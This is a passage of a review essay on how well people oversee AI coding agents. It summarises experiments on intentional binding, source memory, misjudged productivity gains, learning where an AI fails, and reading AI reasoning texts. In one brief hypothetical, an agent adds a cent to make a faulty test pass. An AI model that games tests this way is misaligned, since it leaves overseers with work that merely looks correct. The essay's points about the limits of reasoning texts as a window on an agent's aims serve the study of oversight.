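People who deliberately press a key and then hear a tone tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was. Researchers call this intentional binding, and many use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Sahaï and colleagues describe experiments in which two people shared a key-pressing task. Both showed binding, but only the one who had pressed first reported feeling responsible for the tone. Some researchers took this as a sign that partners form a joint "we". Several earlier studies found weaker binding with machine partners, which seemed to mean that people don't form this "we" with a machine.

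Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested this with 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen. In some trials, the student controlled the cursor alone. In others, the cursor's position was the average of the student's arm position and that of a partner, either the other student or a computer, and the motors let the student feel when the two positions differed. Students pressed one of two virtual buttons, heard a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. Each student did 60 trials of each kind.

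Afterwards the students rated how strongly they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, from −3 to +3. The average was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with the other student and −2.24 with the computer. Yet their average estimates of the delay, which were supposed to measure their sense of control, did not differ reliably between the three.

Within the human pairs, the 22 students who felt they had pressed intentionally showed more binding, compared with their own solo trials, than the 19 who felt they hadn't. Woolford and Suzuki left out five students whose estimates didn't follow the real delays; most of them would otherwise have been in one of these groups. Students who tended to lead the movement also showed more binding than those who followed.

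Woolford and Suzuki found no such pattern with the computer, but their design was unlikely to reveal one. The computer picked a button at random, never switched to another and pulled the student's hand to it. All but two students denied having pressed intentionally, so there weren't two groups to compare. A computer partner that adapted to the person might give a different result. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the link between movement and effect, rather than shared intention. That makes binding a poor guide to whether a developer knows what her agent is doing, especially when the agent reports back after 20 minutes instead of half a second.

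### Remembering whose idea it was

An overseer also needs to remember which parts came from the AI. Psychologists distinguish memory of an item from source memory, the memory of where it came from. A developer may remember a rounding rule correctly but be wrong about who suggested it.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested source memory in 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each one in a few keywords. They had to come up with the ideas themselves for half of the problems, and paste them from the answers of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again with the chatbot for half. In some cases the idea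 and the sentence were both the participant's own, in some both came from the chatbot, and in the rest one came from each.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, all without the original keywords. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether the idea and the wording had been their own or made with AI, and how sure they were of each answer. Fewer than 10 percent had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of the earlier work, so probably few had kept notes.

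People recognised 86.9 percent of the sentences they had worked on, but they were much worse at saying where the ideas had come from. The table gives the study's statistical model estimates of how often a typical participant was right, and how sure participants were about the idea's source on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
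|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer about the idea were 95 percent lower when only the idea came from the chatbot, and 86 percent lower when only the sentence did. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these figures are easy to mistake for drops in accuracy. With no AI involved, participants were right 92.4 percent of the time, so the odds were about 12 to 1. When they took the idea from the chatbot and wrote the sentence themselves, they were right 37.7 percent of the time, so the odds were about 0.6 to 1, which is 95 percent lower. The probability of being right fell by about 55 percentage points. If that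 probability had fallen by 95 percent, participants would have been right only about 1 time in 20.

A typical participant who recognised one of these items claimed the chatbot's idea as her own about 62 percent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have produced that mistake only 50 percent of the time. When the idea was the participant's own and the chatbot had written the sentence, she made the opposite mistake and credited the AI with the idea 36 percent of the time.

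Across all four conditions, raw accuracy was 65.8 percent for ideas and 72.8 percent for sentences. These figures differ from the averages of the table's columns because the table gives the model's estimates for a typical participant. The raw figure for sentences is lower than all four of the model's estimates, so the table is better for comparing conditions than for predicting how many mistakes a group of people will make.

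Zindulka and colleagues explain the results with the source monitoring framework, a long-standing theory of memory. It holds that people infer where a memory came from by its qualities, such as what they saw, where they were, how they felt, and how much mental effort they recall. When those clues are weak, they go by how familiar or easy the material feels. A participant who took an idea from the chatbot and then thought up a sentence about it would remember thinking about the idea, and could mistake that for having come up with it.

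A second model separated remembering from guessing. It estimated that participants who recognised an item remembered the source of an idea 39 percent of the time and of a sentence 62 percent. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the chatbot with sentences. The model didn't fully capture how answers varied from item to item, so these estimates are rough averages.

The results may also partly reflect participants guessing an idea's source from the style of the sentence. They saw the sentence but not the idea, and 58.2 percent said that writing style could help them decide. Someone who couldn't remember where an idea came from might have reasoned that it was probably hers because the sentence sounded like her. That guess is right when the idea and the sentence have the same source and wrong when they don't, which broadly matches the table. Zindulka and colleagues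 recommend using AI for both steps or neither, because this supports memory. If people were guessing from style, following this advice might make their guesses right more often without improving their memory.

Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains much, because people in other studies do little better than chance at identifying AI-written text. But those people were usually judging strangers' writing, and recognising your own is probably easier.

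People also overestimated their overall accuracy, on average by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. These are ratios, so someone who got 50 of the 60 items right would on average have claimed 56 for ideas. People's confidence in a single answer somewhat predicted whether it was right when the idea and the sentence had the same source, but in the mixed conditions it did not predict whether they were right about the idea. When the chatbot had supplied only the idea, they were very slightly more confident when they were wrong. An overseer who rechecks only the parts she feels unsure about would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

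The riskiest case for the developer at the web shop may be a suggestion that she carries out herself. Say the agent proposes rounding half-cents up and she types in the change. A month later, she may remember the rule as her own decision. If it turns out to be wrong, she will blame herself and won't raise her estimate of the agent's error rate. She may also trust the rule more than if she remembered that the agent had proposed it.

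The result may not carry over to programming. Participants wrote short texts in a single sitting, always made the final choice themselves, and couldn't look back at their chats during the test. Zindulka and colleagues expect memory to be worse when an AI system makes decisions on its own, but they haven't tested this. Version control can show a developer when a line changed and who saved it, but not necessarily whose idea it was. Tools that mark AI contributions have the same limitation.

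### Judging how much the AI helped

A developer can know exactly which lines the agent wrote and still misjudge what difference it made. The best-known test is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Where AI was allowed, programmers could choose whether to use it, and those who did mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

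Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. But the tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes when they could use it, while they thought it took 48. Outside experts overestimated the savings even more, with economists predicting 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

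The measured times came from the programmers' own records of how long each task took, and those records contradicted what they believed at the end. The mistake is understandable because nobody did the same task twice. A programmer who fixed a bug with AI in an hour could only guess how long it would have taken without AI. Doing more tasks wouldn't have corrected that guess unless he had added up his times separately for tasks with and without AI.

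Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five had contributed. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting, where programmers worked on large, mature codebases they already knew well. They also couldn't completely rule out effects of the experiment itself. The models are long out of date, so the trial is no longer a good measure of how much AI helps programmers. The gap between what the programmers believed and what their records showed is harder to dismiss, since people using a better model still don't see how long the same task would have taken without it.

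METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI cut the original programmers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new programmers, the estimate was a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, so both intervals include zero.

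METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most, which made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

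Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken them. Some programmers failed to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it bases this view on conversations with participants, and the first trial gave good reason to be wary of what participants say about their own speed. Without a reliable measurement to compare with participants' beliefs, the second trial can't show whether people have got better at judging how much AI helps them.

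Later evidence depends even more on self-reports. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They said it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects the higher answers are overestimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey asked about value rather than time, so the 2025 figure doesn't directly contradict the slowdown. People may get more valuable work done without finishing each task sooner.

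Usage records avoid some of the problems with memory but create others. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff had actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times. The researcher treats these numbers as a soft upper bound and thinks the real productivity gain was much smaller. The analysis covers only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, and the time those tasks would have taken without AI is still a guess, made by a language model instead of a person.

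Developers may misjudge more than how long their work takes. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which more than 80 percent said AI had made them more productive. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which software engineers used an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help were only slightly faster than those without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They then scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about the library. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find mistakes in the AI's code. Among the engineers with AI help, those who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it write code.

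## Experiments on predicting what an AI partner will do

A developer who knows exactly which lines her agent wrote still has to guess how its next job will go. In the invented batch of 100 jobs, knowing that migrations failed more often than other work saved her about a third of the lost time. She can only learn such patterns by watching the agent succeed and fail. Experiments have tested how well people learn this way, mostly with games or short questions, where researchers know the right answer and can show it immediately.

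### Learning where a partner fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an influential experiment that predates today's chatbots. The paper defines the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the AI's answer and returns "true" if the answer is right. The person's mental model is a second function, which uses only the features she can see and returns "true" if she trusts the AI on that input. Where the two functions disagree, she either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

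Participants played an online game set on a factory line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The player could accept Marvin's judgement or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not become experts on defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

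Players improved with practice, though not steadily. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made a mistake on another small red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. She made far more wrong decisions before round 45 than after it.

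Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed only on red squares, for example, than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible boundaries to consider. But when the number of features stayed the same, scores rose as Marvin's errors became more specific, such as failing only on small red circles rather than on all small circles.

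Randomness made learning harder, especially when Marvin could be wrong on either side of the boundary. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on 85 or 70 percent of the objects on the bad side and always right on the rest, and the share of players who chose well still rose over time. In another version, it was wrong on 85 percent of the objects on the bad side and 15 percent of the others, and the share who chose well stayed close to half. The payoffs may have contributed, because accepting an object on the good side in this version earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even a player who had found the boundary gained little from it.

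Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI's errors can look random to a person when they aren't, because the AI uses features the person can't see. Two migrations may look the same to the web shop's developer, although one involves a date format that the agent handles badly. The agent will then seem to her to fail at some migrations for no reason. More practice won't help her predict these failures until she notices the date format.

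The experiment probably overstates how well people can predict what an AI partner will do. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition and dropped those with scores in the bottom quarter to remove spam, but someone who tried honestly and never found the boundary would also have scored badly. This matters less for comparisons between conditions, since every condition lost its lowest scorers. The game also used only a handful of features and told players the result of every round, whereas a developer may not find out for weeks that a fix was wrong.

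Still, the experiment showed that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful an AI partner is. Bansal and colleagues report that equally accurate systems can produce different team results, and they advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if people can learn its errors more easily.

### When an update moves the errors

The same argument applies to a single system that changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, another 2019 paper by the same group, found that replacing a model with a more accurate one could make the team perform worse if the new model made errors on different cases. People had learned when to trust the old model, and they kept trusting the new one in those same cases.

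The prices from the Marvin game show how this can happen. Suppose a player sees 100 objects, and the old version is wrong about 20 of them, all small circles. She knows this, so she accepts the other 80 answers. An update then halves the errors to 10. In the table, "moved" means all 10 errors are on objects for which she used to accept the answer, and "not moved" means all 10 are on small circles.

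| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% accurate | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, 90% accurate, errors moved, player unaware | 70 | 10 | $1.20 |
| New, 90% accurate, errors not moved, player unaware | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, 90% accurate, errors moved, player has relearned | 90 | 0 | $3.60 |

The better model costs her $2.00 per 100 objects until she notices the change. If the errors stay among the small circles, she loses nothing but gains nothing either, because she still computes every small circle. The researchers measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of objects the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, that share is 87.5 percent (70 of 80) when the errors move and 100 percent when they don't.

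*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of the update paper, argues that updates should stay compatible with what users have come to expect. Bansal and colleagues suggest training the new model with a penalty for new errors on inputs where users have learned to trust the old one. This is practical for a classifier that answers one kind of question, but harder for a coding agent, because different users have learned to trust it with different jobs and the vendor would have to know which ones.

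The developer may also take much longer than the player to notice when an update changes where the errors occur. The player lost 16 cents as soon as she accepted a wrong answer. The developer has stopped checking the jobs she trusts, so if the errors move to those jobs, she has no routine way to find out. Under the checking rule, she would start checking them again only if she had already raised her estimate of the error rate. She could avoid this problem by rechecking a few trusted jobs whenever the model changes, provided someone tells her that it has.

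### Learned partners in games

Marvin's errors followed a rule that the researchers had chosen, but a partner that learned its behaviour through training has no such rule for people to discover. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a demanding test of whether people can work with such a partner. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except her own. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner the colour or number of some of that partner's cards. The team scores by laying out cards in each of five colours in order from one to five. Because hints are limited, a good player considers why her partner gave a particular hint and what the partner expects her to do next.

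In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play the game with two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed human-written rules. Other-Play had learned the game by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Its training method discourages private conventions that only a copy of itself would understand, so it should have worked better with unfamiliar partners than most learned players do.

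The teams' scores did not differ significantly between the two partners, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the ratings, which covered teamwork, trust and how easy the partner was to interpret. They generally viewed Other-Play negatively. People can therefore find a learned partner hard to work with even when the team's score does not show it.

This fits the idea that people value predictability for its own sake, but the study doesn't establish it. Participants rated how well they understood their partner, which doesn't measure whether they could have predicted its next hint. They may have disliked Other-Play for other reasons, such as moves that looked like mistakes. A modern language model could explain a hint in words, which neither partner in the experiment could do. Such explanations might help players predict its hints, or might only make them feel that they could.

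Researchers have used chess to observe more closely how people work out what a learned partner can do. In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) let 21 members of a chess club choose their role on every turn. Their partner was Maia, a chess engine trained to predict human moves, which played like an intermediate club player and made human-like mistakes. The players knew it was an AI system but not which one or how strong it was.

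Some players used the choice of role to test Maia. One, whose piece was under attack and undefended, took the hand role to see whether Maia would name that type of piece. This was risky because the hand must move whatever type the brain names, so the player might have lost the piece if Maia had named another. Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because any decent player would find an obvious move, whereas missing one reveals a serious weakness.

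Other players changed their minds after one bad surprise. After an early move lost a knight, one of them took the brain role and limited what Maia could do. Another couldn't tell how good Maia's moves were, but kept relying on it in case it saw further ahead. One player became convinced that Maia was making worse moves on purpose, and another thought it could play well but sometimes chose not to. A simpler explanation is that Maia had learned from people, who also mix good moves with blunders.

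Nargund and colleagues did not count how many players tested Maia or measure whether testing improved anyone's predictions. After they excluded first moves and positions that were already won or lost, moves on turns when a player switched roles lost an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn, against 60 on other turns. They take this as a sign that people are poor at dividing up the work. But players chose when to switch, and confusion about a position could have caused both the switch and the weaker move. A standard measure of how critical a position is did not differ before switches, but it doesn't capture how hard a particular player found the position.

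The researchers chose Maia partly because players couldn't trust it blindly. Players would have had less need to test a stronger engine, at least until it met a position it handled badly. The researchers suggest that designers give people low-stakes chances to try out different divisions of the work. The web shop's developer could do something similar by giving her agent a bug she has already fixed, in a spare copy of the code, before letting it change the real customer records.

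### Expectations of language models

A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so people can try it on only a tiny share of them and have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Someone who watches a model solve a difficult calculus problem will probably expect it to be able to add up a column of figures. People who can do calculus can nearly always add, but a model's abilities needn't be related in the same way.

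Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such generalisations, covering 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgements. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

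This happens because people trust a strong model with more questions, including some that it gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 questions. A weak model has made obvious mistakes, so people give it only 40 of them, and it gets 38 right. A strong model has impressed them, so they give it 95, and it gets 78 right. At Marvin's prices, a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, so the weak model earns 120 cents (38 × 4 − 2 × 16) and the strong one only 40 (78 × 4 − 17 × 16). If a mistake cost only 4 cents, the strong model would earn 244 cents and the weak one 144. The strong model does harm only when people expect it to succeed and it fails, and that harm grows with the price of a mistake.

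The ranking of those models can't be applied to the systems of 2026, which fail on different questions and much less often on the kinds that Vafa and colleagues used. Higher accuracy leaves fewer chances for this kind of harm but doesn't eliminate them, because people also hand over more work to a model that does well. Whether there is less harm overall depends on where the remaining errors lie, which has to be measured again for each model.

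People also judge an answer by how it sounds. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' own confidence, measured by the probabilities they gave to possible answers. When people saw the explanations the models normally gave, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

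When the researchers changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Vendors could therefore change this result by training newer models to sound doubtful when they are likely to be wrong. The three models tested are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of today's gap. Overseers can still misjudge an agent's work when its closing report sounds equally sure about every job.

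### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

One conversation with a chatbot may cover grammar, travel and photographs, and a model may be much better at one of these than another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people apply their opinion of an AI system when the task changes. In the study, 240 adults in the United States each did ten rounds of three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures.

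Before each round, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right. The researchers scripted the AI's answers instead of using a language model. They made it right 30 percent of the time on yes-or-no grammar questions, where guessing would be right about half the time, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. The result therefore doesn't depend on any particular model, but the experiment can't show how people respond to the errors real models make.

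Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's belief was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler statistical model. Once the analysis accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict the first estimate.

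Biswas and colleagues consider this carry-over irrational because they think a rational person would reset her beliefs for an unrelated task. That seems too strict. A system's poor performance on one task is some evidence of how well its makers built it, so a person who knows nothing else about it has reason to lower her expectations a little. The carry-over misled people in this experiment because each accuracy level appeared only once. After a task on which the AI got 90 percent right, its accuracy on the next was either 30 or 60 percent, an average of 45. After the 30 percent task, the average for the next was 75. A real model's abilities may be more closely related, in which case carrying over some of the belief would help.

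Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but too little. To judge this, the researchers asked participants at the start how far one right or wrong answer would shift their belief. From that they worked out how firmly each person held her starting belief, as if she had already seen some number *n* of earlier answers. Bayes' rule then says that after answer number *t*, her belief should move by

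(*f* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

where *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is the belief that Bayes' rule prescribed before that answer. Someone who starts at 60 percent, with *n* equal to 9, should drop by 6 points after one wrong answer. On average, people moved about half as far as the formula required, so she would drop by about 3.

Some of this shortfall may come from the method. Many participants' answers about how far they would shift made little sense, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 changes of belief from 7,200 rounds. Looser rules allowed up to 6,560 and gave nearly the same result. But if *n* was a noisy measure of how firmly people held their beliefs, the analysis would tend to understate how responsive they were. The direction of the result is probably right, even if "half" is too exact, because it agrees with decades of research on how slowly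 people revise their beliefs.

When the researchers considered people's expectations of the AI together with their self-confidence, expectations 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21 percent, while self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14 percent. People who generally trusted automation began with higher expectations of the AI, as did people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy.

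These results suggest a mistake the web shop's developer could make. After the agent has done good work on page layouts for a month, she gives it its first database migration. Some of her high opinion of its layout work carries over to the migration, and if the migration goes wrong, she lowers her opinion too little. She might do better to keep a separate tally for each kind of job. This seems to be difficult to do mentally, but it is easy to do on paper.

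### How to measure what people understand

Researchers use many methods to find out what someone thinks an AI system will do. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, open questions, rating scales, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting, as well as methods in which participants think aloud or explain to the researcher how the system works. They argue that results are hard to compare because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

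A user might wrongly think that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore. An interviewer would learn of this only by asking about files or if the user happened to mention it. A drawing of the system might show the agent, the project and the vendor's servers but omit the connection that would reveal the mistake. If the user rates her understanding from 1 to 7, she may well choose 6, because nothing has gone wrong yet. A prediction test would expose the mistake directly by asking what the agent will do if she tells it to find the database password. But the test's author has to think of that question, whereas an interview can reveal beliefs that nobody expected.

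Another weakness of ratings is that they can vary with the result, as they did in the chess study. Players who won rated how well they and Maia had worked together at 2.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.9 for those who lost or drew, though all of them had the same engine at the same strength. Winning may have improved their opinion, or pairs that worked together well may have won more often, and the ratings don't show which. In either case, they are little help in judging whether a player understood Maia.

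Measuring behaviour avoids relying on what people say about themselves, but the results are hard to interpret. Players looked more widely across the board before they switched roles. But when Nargund and colleagues used only eye movements and timing to predict switches, their program scored 0.51, where guessing scores 0.50. Adding information about the board and the player's earlier choices raised the score to 0.66. Even perfect predictions of when a player would switch would not show what she believed about Maia.

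In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to record people's beliefs as they changed. In 25 pairs, one person described a route on a map and the other drew it. A program stopped them briefly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through to ask about their goal, their partner's intentions and their own reasoning. Afterwards they labelled what they had believed at each of their actions (2,987 in total), using their earlier answers as reminders. Both partners were human, but the method would suit work with an agent. In the larger part of the data, people judged that their partner had understood and agreed with them on 66 percent of actions when the person giving directions could watch the drawing, and on 49 percent when they couldn't. The difference is uncertain because sessions varied widely and each group had only 12 or 13. These figures also measure how well people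 thought they were understood, which may differ from how well their partner understood them.

Prediction tests come closest to measuring what an overseer needs, but the percentage of correct predictions can mislead. The player who thought that Marvin failed only on small red circles was nearly right. Suppose each object was large or small, red or blue, and a circle or a square, with all eight kinds equally common. She would predict Marvin correctly on seven of the eight kinds, or 87.5 percent. But for every eight objects she would earn 8 cents (6 × 4 − 16), a third of the 24 cents that a player who knew the whole boundary would earn. She might still have felt quite sure of herself. None of these experiments compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their predictions of the same system, so they can't show how often people are confident in a mistaken idea of it.

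Predictions about a coding agent are also hard to score, because the same request may succeed one day and fail the next. If the agent completes a certain kind of migration correctly 70 percent of the time, a developer who always predicts success will be wrong 3 times in 10, even though she has judged the agent well. It would be fairer to ask her how many of ten runs will succeed, and then run the job ten times.

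## Experiments on reading an AI partner's aims

An overseer may predict her agent's next job correctly and still be wrong about its aim, because different aims can produce the same edits. Agents also write a good deal about their work, which may help her identify the aim. For example, the web shop's agent might write that a test requires one more cent and then add a cent to the total. The developer knows why it made the edit only if she reads the text correctly and the stated reason is what produced the edit.

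### Which sentence made the difference

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write a later sentence, the target, again. If the new version meant something different, they called the deleted sentence a cause of the target. In symbols, sentence *c* is a cause of target *t* when

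*M*(*q*, all sentences before *t*) ≉ *M*(*q*, all sentences before *t* except *c*)

Here *q* is the problem, *M* is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The model always took the most probable next word, so the two versions couldn't differ by chance. A second language model scored how similar they were, and the researchers used only the clear cases. They checked its judgements on 200 sentences by hand and found them all correct.

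Levy and colleagues made 50 questions from texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while working on 15 school arithmetic problems. Each question gave readers a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of it. As a hint, readers saw how the target would begin without the causal sentence. All 80 readers had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Readers averaged 29.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best reader scored 48 percent. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

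In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target simply states that each sprint is 60 metres. In paraphrase, readers chose between these earlier sentences:

- A: James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- C: Let me break this down step by step.
- D: First, let's understand the components.

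The answer is C, though B looks right because it contains the distance. When the researchers deleted C, the model began a different sentence about what it should find first. It still wrote that each sprint was 60 metres when they deleted B, presumably because the distance is also in the problem.

Pooling the readers' answers helped only a little. At least half the readers picked the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority answers as 42 percent, but its introduction, results and discussion give 40 percent. The lower figure must be correct, because 40 percent of 25 is 10, while 42 percent would be 10.5. The result is also uncertain, since random guessing would get 10 or more right about 7 percent of the time.

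### What the readers got wrong

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how models use reasoning text. Their evidence supports this for the texts they tested, but a reader can make this mistake and still understand what the text says. In another question, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. The most popular answer was an early sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many. It wasn't a cause, because the sentence just before the target repeats that fact and the model could do without the first one. Deleting one sentence can't reveal a fact's influence if the fact appears twice. Readers who picked the early sentence had still followed the arithmetic.

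The average also combines very different results for the two models. Readers scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 percent on Qwen-3's, compared with about 25 percent expected from guessing. Perhaps readers mostly picked the sentence that contained the relevant fact, which raised their score on one set of questions and lowered it on the other.

The easy problems may have made the task harder for readers, because a model that can do a sum without writing much down doesn't depend heavily on any one sentence. On a hard problem, it may need an intermediate result that appears in only one place, which a reader might find easier to spot. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that people could concentrate on the links between sentences, and they expect the same result in other subjects. Both models date from 2025, and systems have changed a great deal since.

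*ReasoningFlow* (2026) partly answers these objections. Using competition mathematics and a different model, QwQ-32B, it compared the links between steps suggested by the wording of the model's reasoning with the model's measured dependence on each step. To measure dependence, the researchers blocked the model's access to an earlier step and recorded how far the probabilities for a later step shifted. The two sets of links didn't match, and any agreement came mainly from steps being close together. No readers took part, so this doesn't replicate the test on people, but it suggests that the mismatch isn't limited to easy arithmetic or to tests that delete sentences.

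None of the 50 questions was about an aim, and sometimes the developer doesn't need this skill. If her agent writes that it will add a cent to make a faulty test pass, she doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to that one. The result matters more when the agent's text contains more than one possible reason. Suppose it discusses correct invoices for a page and mentions the test once. The amount of text on a subject is a poor guide to its influence, but she will naturally take the page on invoices as the reason for the edit.

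### What people can check in a reasoning text

People are much better at judging whether a step in an AI's reasoning is true than at judging which step mattered most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, put single errors into texts that GPT-5 had written in six formats, then showed 50 people a mixture of sound and altered texts. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5 percent of the time and reported an error in only 7.7 percent of the sound texts. They agreed much less about which step led most directly to the answer, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

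Slightly more participants preferred a format that sets out a plan and then follows it, although they did worse with it. They located 57.1 percent of the errors in this format and reported errors in 19.2 percent of the texts that had none. Each person judged only one text per format in this part of the study, so all these percentages rest on a few dozen answers at most. The texts were also short, averaging about four steps.

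Real reasoning texts can run to more than a hundred steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example and work out their causes. The users complained that the text was long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions once the model started correcting itself. One user judged the plan first, another went to the key assumptions, and a third watched for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. To check a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

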